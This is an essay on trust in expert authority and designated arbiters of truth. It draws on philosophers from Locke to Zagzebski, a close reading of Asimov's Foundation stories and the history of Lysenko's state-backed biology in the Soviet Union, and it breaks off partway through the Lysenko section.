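# Trusting an Authority to Judge Truth: Objections to Official Expert Consensus, from Asimov's Foundation to AI Models

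## Why people rely on experts, and what a final arbiter adds

People learn most of what they know about medicine, history, physics and law from others. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis, courts accept a laboratory's chemical analysis, and children learn that the earth goes round the sun years before they could follow a proof. Philosophers call this deference, which means believing something because a person or body judged better placed to know says so. An epistemic authority is a person or body whose word is a good reason for others to believe a claim. Some societies go further and appoint a designated arbiter, a body with the official role of settling what counts as true on some question. Churches have appointed arbiters for doctrine, and states have appointed them for science and public health. Companies now face a similar choice when they write rules for what their AI models should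 treat as true.

Arguments about official expert bodies often conflate three claims: that experts usually know more about their subject than other people do, that one body should speak for the experts, and, most ambitiously, that this body's verdict should be final. A person can accept that geologists know more about rocks than everyone else without wanting an official body to speak for them. A person might also welcome a public body that reports what geologists think, but not want to stop anyone, including geologists, from contradicting it. Most objections to official expert consensus are to appointing the body or making its verdict final. Few serious critics deny that experts know more, though defenders of official bodies often respond as if critics had denied it.

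A scientific consensus is wide agreement among researchers in a field. It can exist even if no organization has declared it, and it does not require unanimity. In *Appeals to Authority*, a textbook chapter on critical thinking, Battersby advises laypeople to keep trusting the dominant view of a reliable field when only a few of its members dissent.

### Even scientists take most things on trust

Enlightenment philosophers distrusted beliefs taken from other people. Battersby quotes John Locke, who compared other people's opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to spend it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that nobody can avoid relying on other people's beliefs, and that people who tried would end up with worse beliefs.

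Hardwig started from things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He did have evidence about the people who told him these things. In his formula, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons concern A's training and inquiry and don't establish the claim itself, so a sound chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence for the claim.

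B often cannot get that evidence. B has not done the inquiry, may lack the talent to do it, cannot assess the results, and may not even understand them. Hardwig cited his own struggle with freshman calculus as a reason to think he would never possess the evidence for relativity. B can check up on A, but mostly by asking other experts, which extends B's dependence on experts. Someone who insisted on thinking independently about everything would hold beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

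Scientists are in the same position, even inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. The experimenters could not have revised the theory in light of their results, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Hardwig argued that either people can know things without holding the evidence for them, or the community knows these things and no individual does.

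This argument strongly supports deferring to experts but only weakly supports having a final arbiter. Nobody in the physicists' network had the last word. The physicists met to argue over the analysis before publishing the article, and William Bugg, the team member who described the work to Hardwig, expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

Hardwig also thought a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. He thought these suspicions matter less among peers, because peers can test the argument themselves and will discover a colleague's bias. An arbiter whose rulings nobody may reopen removes that protection. It also makes it more dangerous for an expert body to be captured, that is, taken over by people who want particular answers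 from it.

There is still a good case for appointing a body to speak for the experts. Hardwig conceded that people cannot defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are, and that when experts split, a layperson can only suspend belief or settle the matter on some nonrational ground. A novice, someone who must choose between experts without being able to judge their evidence directly, faces a hard problem. A public body that gathers a field's views and states them in one place spares millions of novices from each having to solve it alone. It can report what the experts agree on, how sure they are and what they still dispute. Some decisions also can't be put off. A health ministry ordering vaccines, for example, has to act on somebody's reading of the evidence.

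### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gives the most demanding answer in the literature to how much a layperson's own reasons should still count once they have found a real expert. She argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and does not simply join them (quoted in Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*). Philosophers call this preemption, and Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her account, someone is an authority for me if I carefully judge for myself that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the question out myself.

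Raz's argument for replacement is about track records. For example, an expert might answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time while you get 70% right, with your mistakes independent of hers.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert is right | 63% | 27% |
| Expert is wrong | 7% | 3% |

You disagree on 34% of questions (27 plus 7), and the expert is right on about 79% of those (0.27/0.34). If you always follow her, you will be right 90% of the time. If you overrule her in one disagreement out of five, with no special skill at picking the right ones, you will be right 86% of the time. Your own opinion will seem like a good reason to overrule her each time, but doing so makes you less accurate on average.

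But replacing your view with the expert's loses information, as the same table shows. When the two of you agree, the expert is right 0.63/0.66 of the time, or about 95%. If you discard your own view, you will be 90% confident in every case, which is too low when you would have agreed with her and too high when you would not. You will be less well calibrated, meaning that your stated confidence will match less closely how often you turn out to be right. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, raised the related objection that replacement gives odd results when the layperson and the authority already share a belief, perhaps even for the same reasons.

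The loss can affect what one ought to believe as well as how firmly. Arnon Keren pointed out that a believer, unlike an investor deciding whether to sell a share, can also suspend judgement. At 79%, believing the expert is worthwhile only if a false belief is less than about four times as bad as a true one is good. At 90%, the limit is nine times. Someone whose ratio is between about four and nine should therefore suspend judgement when they disagree with the expert, but won't if they have discarded their own opinion. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) replied that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that one does best to follow the expert in that as well. But she granted that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold belief more often.

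The best defence of replacement is that the layperson's reasons are not independent of the expert's. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines a pupil who hears that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience tells her otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too, and took it into account. If she now adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgement she has every reason to think better than her own. If the expert is still right 90% of the time and you 70%, but the expert's answer already takes account of all the evidence your opinion provides, the two of you disagree on 25% of questions. The expert is right on 90% of those, exactly as often as when you agree.

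Whether an expert's judgment should add to a layperson's own reasons or replace them depends largely on what the expert has already seen. Grundmann's argument for replacing them holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. Grundmann regards exceptions as atypical, which is plausible for a pupil and Einstein but less so for a new disease or a local problem, where a nurse or a farmer may have seen something the expert committee has not. A second expert's agreement also adds less than it seems to when there is correlated error, meaning mistakes that experts share because they rely on the same sources, training or leader.

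Replacement also has trouble with obviously bad advice. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should refuse, yet the doctor's judgment is supposed to have replaced the patient's own medical opinions. Jennifer Lackey rejected the whole view for this reason. Grundmann answers that an expert's judgment replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient can still use other reasons, and one of the most useful is how many other experts agree. This rescues the theory but makes it harder to use in support of a final arbiter, because counting agreement works as a check only while other experts are free to say that the doctor is wrong.

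Zagzebski, who set out to defend even the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, accepts something close to this. C. A. J. Coady had warned that the powerful people in an institution may not be its wisest. In reply, she agreed that when those in power lead a community's reflection, there is a strong bias towards keeping them in power. A community therefore has to listen to outside criticism and internal dissent. On her account, authorities also hold their position only as long as the believer's own judgement supports it, so a state can appoint an arbiter but cannot make the arbiter an authority for anyone. Baril questions how far this applies to moral and religious matters, where working out one's own beliefs may be part of living well, even if someone else has a better record.

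### Mill and Peirce on having the last word

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument against treating any judgment as final. Mill wrote that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute, and so assume they are infallible. Silencing a true opinion takes away the chance to correct an error, and even silencing a false one takes away the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. Mill argued that good character and learning don't prevent this mistake, using the example of Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened ruler of the ancient world, and who persecuted the Christians in the sincere belief that he was holding society together.

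Mill considered at length the objection that everyone has to act on fallible judgement. Governments levy taxes and fight wars without being certain they are right, and nobody says they are claiming infallibility. On this view, they can also suppress an opinion they have good grounds to think false and harmful without claiming infallibility. Mill's answer is useful for thinking about expert bodies. He saw a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. Acting on an opinion requires only the presumption, which is reasonable only because others were free to attack the opinion and failed. He wrote that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence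 if nobody could question it.

Mill also rejects the argument that a censor may protect a doctrine because society needs it, whether or not it is true. A doctrine's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as its truth.

Mill's argument allows a government to set up a panel, publish its findings and base a law on them, as long as people may go on saying that the panel is wrong. He did not oppose expertise either, since he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. Free discussion protects the ninety-nine, because the hundredth can speak and others can answer. Strictly, his argument is about preventing people from being heard. It is less clear how far it applies when nobody bans anything but a ruling still determines who gets funding, a job or an audience. He did think, though, that social stigma silenced more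 people than the law in the England of his day.

In *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1877) treated doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to get rid of it, and then asked which ways of settling opinion work. Clinging to a belief on one's own doesn't work, because other people's disagreement keeps unsettling it. Peirce then considered having the state settle opinion instead, through an institution that would "keep correct doctrines before the attention of the people", teach them to the young, and stop anyone from teaching the contrary. He called this the method of authority. He credited it with raising temples and holding creeds together for ages, and thought there was perhaps nothing better for most people.

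Peirce argued that the method of authority fails because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will always notice that people in other countries and other centuries believed differently. They then realise that they hold their own views only because of where they grew up, and they begin to doubt them. This prediction is shaky, since Peirce himself admitted that some organised faiths had lasted longer than anything except geological epochs.

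His other, better objection is that the state cannot apply the method of authority wrongly, because, as he later put it in *The Fixation of Belief*, "the only test on that method is what the state thinks". In science, an investigator can follow the rules badly and find out, because the facts do not depend on anyone's opinion of them. An expert panel that tests its rulings against evidence is following the scientific method, even if it is an official body. It switches to the method of authority when its rulings count as correct because the panel made them, since it then has no way to discover its own mistakes.

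### Deferring without an appointed body

Some people who favour a great deal of deference do without an arbiter. In *Common sense as a prior*, an essay on an internet forum, Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Its members should have shown their reliability in ways that many others would accept, such as scientific achievement or success in a competitive field. Picking the people who impress you personally is a mistake, because they probably share your blind spots. In a large and varied group, individual errors may cancel out.

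The proposal still relies on experts, since the coalition would mostly tell you to listen to physicists about physics. But the coalition's opinions "are not the last word", and someone with new evidence may reasonably depart from them. Beckstead's test for an unconventional idea is whether you can convince people like those in the coalition by fair means. Beating them in an argument does not count. For example, the world's cleverest creationist could easily beat an ordinary schoolchild in a debate about evolution, and the child should hardly change their mind.

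Beckstead's proposal creates no office that anyone could capture. But it gives no settled rule for combining the coalition members' views, and each believer has to guess what the coalition would think. His rough guide to membership is the top tenth of people with an Ivy League or equivalent education, and their similar schooling could easily lead them to the same mistakes. The proposal is also advice to individuals. Two officials could follow it conscientiously and reach different estimates of what trustworthy people believe about a chemical in the water supply, but they would still have to agree on one legal limit.

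## Asimov's Foundation: scholars who only compare authorities, and experts who rule in secret

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation Trilogy* collects nine science fiction stories about scholars who try to preserve civilisation through the fall of a galactic empire. Asimov had the idea in 1941, as a 21-year-old chemistry student who had read Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome twice. The magazine *Astounding* published eight of the stories between May 1942 and January 1950. Asimov then wrote an introductory one, and the three books came out from 1951 to 1953. When he reread them thirty years later, he was alarmed to find that they consisted almost entirely of thoughts and conversations. Many of the conversations are about whom to believe.

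When the story starts, the Empire has lasted twelve thousand years. The mathematician Hari Seldon has invented psychohistory, a way to predict how huge populations will behave, much as physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. He calculates that Trantor, the capital, will be in ruins within three centuries, and that thirty thousand years of war and ignorance will follow. He believes he can cut this to one thousand. His plan begins with the Foundation, a colony of scholars who are supposed to write an encyclopedia of all human knowledge.

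In the first part of *Foundation*, the government tries Seldon for spreading these predictions. The prosecutor asks whether he can prove his mathematics is valid, and Seldon replies, "Only to another mathematician." The prosecutor complains that truth should be clearer than that. Seldon answers that thermodynamics is true even though many intelligent people could not design an engine. He is right, but anyone with an obscure and worthless theory could say the same. The judges are novices who cannot follow the proof or wait three centuries to see whether Trantor falls. The chief judge avoids the question by exiling Seldon's followers to Terminus, a planet at the edge of the galaxy. Seldon had been preparing for the move for two and a half years.

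### Lord Dorwin's scientific method

Fifty years later, Lord Dorwin, the Chancellor of the Empire, visits Terminus. He is an amateur archaeologist who wants to know which planet the human race came from. Some scholars say it orbited Sirius, and others prefer Alpha Centauri, 61 Cygni or Sol, our sun. On Terminus he is delighted to find a book by Lameth, who argued for a planet of Arcturus. Lameth wrote eight hundred years earlier and based his book largely on the work of an earlier scholar, Gleen.

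Salvor Hardin, the mayor of Terminus City, asks why Dorwin doesn't go to Arcturus and look for himself. Dorwin finds the suggestion crude. He owns the works of the great archaeologists, and he says the scientific method is to weigh them against each other and decide who is probably right.

Hardin later tells the rulers of Terminus that the whole galaxy has the same disease, a worship of the past. He connects it to a power plant that melted down after bad repairs. Dorwin had said that good technicians were hard to find and that the government was considering restricting nuclear power, apparently without having thought of training more technicians. Hardin argues that people who regard knowledge as complete stop teaching anyone how to add to it, and eventually can't maintain what they already have.

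Dorwin can reasonably rely on other scholars, since a chancellor cannot excavate every site he reads about, and Hardwig's physicists relied on colleagues just as heavily. He even says that he must check how reliable Lameth's observations are before accepting them. But nobody else is excavating either. Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and in Dorwin's field those people have been dead for centuries. His authorities are also not independent. If Lameth took his observations from Gleen, Dorwin has counted one piece of evidence twice by treating their agreement as support.

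Dorwin's description of his method would also fit systematic reviews, which are some of the most respected work in modern medicine. Researchers collect all the studies they can find on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, then compare them and draw a conclusion, usually without treating any patients themselves. But unlike Dorwin, who compares opinions, they compare measurements, so a trial of 5,000 patients by unknown doctors will normally count for more than a trial of 50 by a famous one. Good reviewers decide in advance how they will search and which studies they will accept, so others can repeat the work and see whether they left out inconvenient results. They also check whether two articles report on the same patients, which would be the problem of Lameth and Gleen again.

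Even so, a review depends on the studies it includes. If ten trials all measured strokes badly in the same way, combining them would produce a precise but wrong answer. Many reviews conclude that the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and researchers can then run a better trial and update the review. If they only reviewed old trials and never ran new ones, they would be doing what Dorwin does.

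### The committee that waited for instructions

Dorwin's archaeology is a hobby, but the scholars of the Encyclopedia Committee govern the planet Terminus. The Committee's board of five physical scientists has full power over about a million people, of whom no more than 150,000 work on the Encyclopedia. When the neighbouring province of Anacreon breaks away from the Empire and demands a military base on Terminus, the board replies that the planet belongs to the Emperor, who will protect it.

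Hardin has a logician analyse the Empire's treaty with Anacreon. The logician finds that about 90% of it is meaningless and that the rest gives Anacreon no obligations and the Empire no powers. He also analyses a secret recording of everything Dorwin said about imperial support during five days of talks, and finds nothing left after he removes the vague and empty statements.

The board accepts the analysis and turns to a different authority, Seldon, who left a vault that will open on the Foundation's fiftieth anniversary, six days away. Jord Fara, one of the trustees, reasons that Seldon, as the greatest psychologist of his age, must have foreseen the crisis and left them a solution. Hardin tells the trustees that they have always relied "on authority or on the past – never on yourselves". He adds that if Seldon could see a solution fifty years ago, they should be able to see it now.

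That last argument is weak, because Seldon had a science that the people on Terminus lacked. He had sent only one first-class psychologist there, who taught his pupils just the basics. Hardin has a better argument about Seldon's motives. He asks why Seldon, if he foresaw the danger and wanted to help them prepare, put them on a planet with almost no metal and did not warn the first settlers. Someone who knows no psychohistory can still ask whether an expert acts like someone who wants to inform them.

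When the vault opens, a recording of Seldon announces that the Encyclopedia project "is a fraud, and always has been". He never cared whether anyone published a single volume. He used the project to get a charter from the Emperor, attract the people he needed and keep them busy until it was too late to turn back. He says the solution to the crisis is obvious but doesn't explain it. Hardin, whose allies are seizing the government while the board watches the recording, has already worked it out. He will persuade the three other local kingdoms that letting Anacreon have the Foundation's nuclear power would endanger them.

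The board was wrong to wait, but Fara was right that Seldon had foreseen the crisis. Seldon had not been honest about it, though. He told the chief judge that the encyclopedia would be his only activity, and shortly afterwards he assured a colleague that he never lied about psychohistoric findings. Anyone deciding whether to trust him has to consider both his competence and his honesty, and his correct predictions are evidence only of his competence.

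Hardin himself becomes more deferential with age. Thirty years later, his ambassador to Anacreon doubts that anyone could chart a thousand years of history. Hardin replies that neither of them is a psychologist and that Seldon surely did what he claimed. He has some evidence, since Seldon sealed his first message fifty years before the crisis it described. But he now thinks he should let events drift until only one course of action remains, because Seldon said a crisis would look like that.

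### Priests who cannot repair their machines

After the first crisis, Hardin gives the four kingdoms nuclear power, clinics and factories. Their people regard science as magic, so he presents it as a religion. Priests train on Terminus, where they learn to run the machines by rote and to believe in the ritual. The best students stay there to do research, which keeps the kingdoms from developing their own expertise. One priest knows a radioactive treatment for cancer as the Holy Food. The king of Anacreon appears at festivals in a glowing aura, and even the priests who work the trick believe in it.

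Asimov remarks that the chief characteristic of the religion of science is that it works, and the Foundation uses it to win a war without a battle. When the regent of Anacreon sends a fleet against Terminus, the priests go on strike and cut off Anacreon's light, heat and water. A priest aboard the flagship curses the ship just as someone in a distant temple shuts it down by remote control, and the crew mutinies.

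The priests of Anacreon cure cancer and keep the lights on, and a track record like that usually justifies deference, so it is reasonable for people to trust them. But the same priests teach that the king is half a god and that attacking the Foundation will damn one's soul. Working power plants are good evidence that the priests know how to run them, but not that they are right about the king. The technical and religious claims are hard to separate because the priests teach them as a single doctrine.

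Errors also become hard to correct. When someone tampers with a temple's power plant and contaminates a city, everyone, including the priests, takes it for divine vengeance. An engineer would have asked how a person could get at the controls. The case illustrates Peirce's objection that the method of authority has no way to discover its own mistakes.

About seventy-five years after the strike, the religion has become a danger to the Foundation. In the fifth part of *Foundation*, the politician Ankor Jael warns that people who use a dogma as a weapon can rarely be sure that nobody will turn it on them. He thinks a rival, Jorane Sutt, could rally the priests against the government in the name of orthodoxy and make himself king. That would be capture, and the Foundation has made it easier by teaching millions of people to obey whoever speaks for the faith. The religion has also stopped spreading,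 because foreign rulers know what happened to Anacreon and refuse to let priests in. Hober Mallow, a trader who becomes mayor, sells the machines without the religion instead.

Mallow finds that the Empire has the same weakness without any religion. Its power stations run automatically, and a hereditary caste of technicians looks after them. When Mallow asks one technician whether he could repair a generator after an accident, the man loses his temper and throws him out. The technician says that it is "unscientific to suppose meaningless cases", a line quoted in Shmoop's study guide *Foundation Philosophy (Science) Quotes*. He thinks the generators will last for ever, so he has never needed to know how they work.

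Most people who run complicated equipment today could not design it either. A hospital technician can safely run a scanner by following a procedure, without knowing the physics, because the hospital can call an engineer. The Empire has no engineers left, and the only ones Anacreon can call live on Terminus and answer to its mayor.

### An authority that has to deceive

Seldon founded a second colony at what he called "the other end of the Galaxy" and told the public almost nothing about it. This Second Foundation consists of psychologists who can read and alter other people's emotions. They know Seldon's Plan for the next thousand years, secretly intervene when history departs from it, and expect to rule in the end.

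In his first recording, Seldon says he kept the Plan secret because people on Terminus would have had more choices if they had known it, and his equations could not have handled the extra variables. Hardin explains to his ambassador that psychohistory works only on crowds who do not know what their actions will lead to. People who learn of a forecast about themselves can act differently because of it and so make it false.

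Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, but that doesn't always make secrecy necessary. Suppose that 1,000 drivers will cross a bridge tomorrow if nobody forecasts the traffic, and that one driver will stay at home for every four cars in a published forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would keep 250 drivers at home, so it would be wrong. A forecast of 800 would keep 200 at home, and exactly 800 would cross. Someone who understands how the public will react can sometimes publish a forecast that remains true after everyone has read it. To justify secrecy, Seldon has to claim that a galaxy's history involves too many reactions to calculate.

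This argument for secrecy applies only to predictions of human behaviour. The ruins on Arcturus stay the same whatever anyone believes about them, and a poison is just as deadly after a chemist publishes the lethal dose. Officials who hide a chemist's finding because they fear a panic are predicting how the public will react, and the chemist may know no more about that than anyone else.

If Seldon is right, the case for deceiving people is strong, since telling them the truth could deprive them of twenty-nine thousand years of civilisation. But nobody outside the Second Foundation can check whether he is right, including about his claim that disclosure would wreck the Plan. Mill argued that a doctrine's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth, and that applies here too. The stories also give some reason to doubt that the Plan is so fragile. During the second crisis, Hardin has guessed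 much of what is coming and has told five other people. He worries that this is why two events that he thinks Seldon meant to coincide are a few months apart, but the crisis still ends as Seldon predicted.

Secrecy also makes Seldon's record look better than it is. Each time a prediction comes true, people on Terminus take it as proof of his science, not knowing that the Second Foundation may have helped it along. Seldon points out that he will have listeners only if they survived the crisis, so any audience he has is likely to be one for which the Plan has worked so far.

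### The Mule

Three centuries after the Foundation began, a conqueror known as the Mule attacks it. He is a mutant who can permanently change people's emotions, making his worst enemies loyal to him. He violates psychohistory's assumptions that no single person matters much and that people will keep reacting to events in the same ways.

Indbur, the mayor at the time, is not worried. He concludes that the Foundation must win again because it has always won. He arranges to broadcast news of Seldon's next message as widely as possible and forbids any speculation about it beforehand. He also orders his most effective allies, the independent traders, to split their ships among his fleets. Their ambassador accuses him of daring to do this only because he expects Seldon to solve the crisis.

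Seldon's image then appears and calmly analyses the wrong crisis. He describes a civil war between the traders and the central government. The traders had planned this war but called it off when the Mule attacked. While the audience is shouting, the power fails. Indbur collapses and surrenders, and the Mule occupies Terminus the next day.

In the same message, Seldon puts the chance that the Plan would stay on course for its first three centuries at 94.2%. That leaves about one chance in seventeen of failure, so a single failure doesn't show that he was badly calibrated. But he calculated the figure assuming that his model of human beings was correct, so it could not include the chance that someone like the Mule would make the model wrong. Indbur made the cruder mistake of treating a probable success as certain.

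The Second Foundation misjudges the Mule as well. Its leader, the First Speaker, later admits his colleagues expected the Mule's powers to make him a megalomaniac. They failed to see that he could control people out of his sight, or how much he suffered from being sterile. By the time they found out, he had conquered the Foundation. To trap him, they let his fleet destroy the planet Tazenda, killing millions despite a partial evacuation. The First Speaker blames himself for these deaths. Most of the victims did not know he existed, so they could hardly have objected to his plan or told him what he had missed.

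The psychologists survive to set this trap only because of Bayta Darell, an outsider with no training in psychology. She works out that a clown she has befriended is the Mule, then kills a scientist who is about to tell him where the Second Foundation is. The psychologists eventually defeat the Mule by altering his mind, and spend the last story getting history back on course. By then the people of Terminus know that hidden guardians exist, and some hate the idea, so the psychologists trick them into believing that they themselves have destroyed the Second Foundation.

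### Did Asimov favour rule by experts?

Asimov mocks Dorwin, the Encyclopedia board and Indbur for trusting authority, but he lets Seldon be right about nearly everything and gives the final victory to people who rule by deceit. Critics have disagreed about how to interpret this.

Elkins (1976), in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, reads the series as a defence of government by a "techno-bureaucratic elite". He cites the psychologists' recognition in *Second Foundation* that ordinary people would resent being ruled by them, and the First Speaker's contempt for a galaxy of "stubborn and stupid human beings". Elkins compares psychohistory with the crude Marxism of the 1930s, which treated history as a machine with a fixed outcome. Stalin's government was promoting this version of Marxism in the years before it ruled on genetics. Elkins argues that Marx himself thought people who understood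 the laws of history could use them to free themselves, whereas in Asimov's galaxy only the psychologists may understand those laws. He suspects that readers like the series because they too feel at the mercy of forces they can't understand, and find it comforting to leave matters to experts.

Elkins also rightly points out that Asimov's characters confuse predicting history with controlling it. Seldon's mathematics is supposed to show what will happen anyway, but the Plan succeeds because the psychologists keep stepping in. Elkins is less convincing when he says that everyone else in the books is a passive pawn. He attributes to Hardin a line about doing "one hundred percent of nothing" that belongs to Mallow. Mallow can do nothing in his war because he has already made the enemy's factories dependent on Foundation machines.

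The first book supports a different reading. Shmoop takes Hardin's side throughout, says that Dorwin doesn't know what the scientific method is, and treats the god-king of Anacreon as a warning about people who don't question what they are told. Asimov liked a remark by the critic James Gunn, who attributed the stories' appeal to their "permutations and reversals of ideas". Much of the first book works that way. The religion that saves Terminus in one story is an obstacle by Mallow's time, and he tells its defenders that men like them opposed it when it was new.

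Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, finds a lasting preference for large, central governments across Asimov's career. In a 1987 editorial, Asimov wrote that if someone had to govern him, he would choose a distant bureaucrat over the neighbourhood bully. Reger compares the Second Foundation to the philosophers whom Plato wanted to raise apart from everyone else and put in charge. But he also reports that Asimov wrote about the Mule reluctantly, at Campbell's insistence, and that Asimov later turned against both Foundations. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), the hero, Golan Trevize, must choose who will control the galaxy. He rejects the military rule of the first Foundation and the psychic rule of the second, which Reger calls "twin forms of enlightened despotism". Instead, he chooses to join humanity into a shared mind in which people keep their individual awareness.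 Reger sees this as Asimov's way of getting the benefits of unity without an authoritarian government. However, Trevize makes the choice for everyone in the galaxy without consulting them.

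## Soviet genetics: a state decides a scientific question

In the 1940s, when Asimov was publishing his first Foundation stories, the Soviet Communist Party ruled on how heredity works, backing the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes exist, against most of the country's geneticists. From August 1948, biologists had to treat his theory as fact, and genetics did not fully return to Soviet universities until after 1964.

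Geneticists already knew that parents pass on traits through genes, which sit on chromosomes. They also knew that a plant's growing conditions don't normally change its genes, so exposing a wheat plant to cold does not make its offspring hardier. Lysenko held that every part of an organism carries heredity, and that breeders can "retrain" a plant's descendants by changing the conditions it grows in. He named the doctrine after Ivan Michurin, a famous fruit breeder who had just died and had not held these views.

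### Quick results for a hungry country

*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces Lysenko's rise to a technique called vernalization. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and hard frosts can kill it. Lysenko chilled the seed and sowed it in spring instead. Botanists had studied the effect of chilling since the nineteenth century without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko said it would raise them greatly, and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

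In 1929 four plant scientists called the method promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. The government ignored them and ordered farms to start using it in 1931. Stalin's forced collectivisation had badly damaged agriculture, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials wanted quick results, and Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists promised them in four to five.

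By 1935 vernalization had failed. According to *Revelations in science*, an article in the magazine Huxley, it barely raised yields, took a lot of labour, needed twice as much seed to make up for damaged grain, and made a dangerous fungal disease more likely. Soyfer writes in *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (2001) that Lysenko falsified results to keep the government's support. Lysenko also blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

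Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding. When the agriculture minister told him to help Lysenko, he helped in good faith. The government removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to give the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

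### The Central Committee approves a theory

Geneticists kept criticising Lysenko and teaching even after Vavilov's death. In 1948 a Party official, Yuri Zhdanov, also accused Lysenko of suppressing other approaches. But Stalin had written to Lysenko in October 1947 that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology. Stalin himself believed that acquired traits could be inherited. Another famine had just killed about two million people, and Lysenko was promising a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800.

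On 31 July 1948, Lysenko opened a session of the agricultural academy with a speech that Stalin had reviewed. About 700 people attended. Of the 56 other speakers, eight defended genetics or asked for free discussion. Lysenko began his closing speech by answering a note about the Party's attitude: "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it." The audience rose and applauded.

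Three of the eight recanted at once and others later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him. Zhdanov apologised to Stalin and confessed in *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* that he had looked for a "rational seed" in the geneticists' views when he should have attacked them.

Lysenko offered evidence. In the closing speech, published in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), he described grafting a tomato with ordinary leaves and yellow fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Most seeds from the red tomatoes grew into plants like their parent, but six plants had ordinary leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit. He concluded that the sap had carried hereditary traits across the graft. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii suspected that the two varieties had simply cross-pollinated. Lysenko answered that such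 a cross always has red fruit in the first generation, which is a rule of the genetics he rejected. In any case, a few stray seeds of the yellow variety would have produced the yellow-fruited plants he described.

A fair test would have required growing ungrafted plants beside the grafted ones and counting the odd offspring of each. Lysenko rejected control groups and statistics, as *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* notes in comparing recent US health policy with his approach. He told the academy that "science is the enemy of chance" and mocked genetics for relying on it. But chance lets geneticists make exact predictions. If a breeder crosses two red-fruited hybrids, each seedling has one chance in four of bearing yellow fruit. Among 400 seedlings, about 100 should be yellow, and 19 times in 20 the number will fall between 83 and 117. If the breeder counted 150, there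 would be good reason to doubt the theory.

### How the ruling protected the error

A false claim about crops is normally exposed when a rival repeats the experiment, a journal prints the result, students hear about it, or farmers notice a poor harvest. After August 1948, the Soviet government blocked all of these checks.

The penalties began with job losses. In a decree of 26 August, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), the Academy of Science of the USSR removed two senior biologists from their positions and closed three laboratories. The minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Estimates of the damage vary with what people count. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, reported that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He estimated that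 several thousand people in total were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership. A widely repeated figure for Lysenko's whole campaign is more than 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned.

The same decree replaced geneticists on the editorial boards of biology journals with Lysenko's supporters and required publishers to make room for the supporters' work. Research institutes had to revise their 1948–50 plans and their training of new scientists to suit the doctrine. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in their experiments, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work would have had to start again. Prezent took over the teaching of Darwinism at both Moscow and Leningrad universities. Robert M. Young, who met former biologists in the Soviet Union in 1971, dates the damage to teaching earlier, reporting that no genetics textbook appeared between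 1938 and the early 1960s. Borinskaya and colleagues, however, say that schools and universities taught genetics until 1948.

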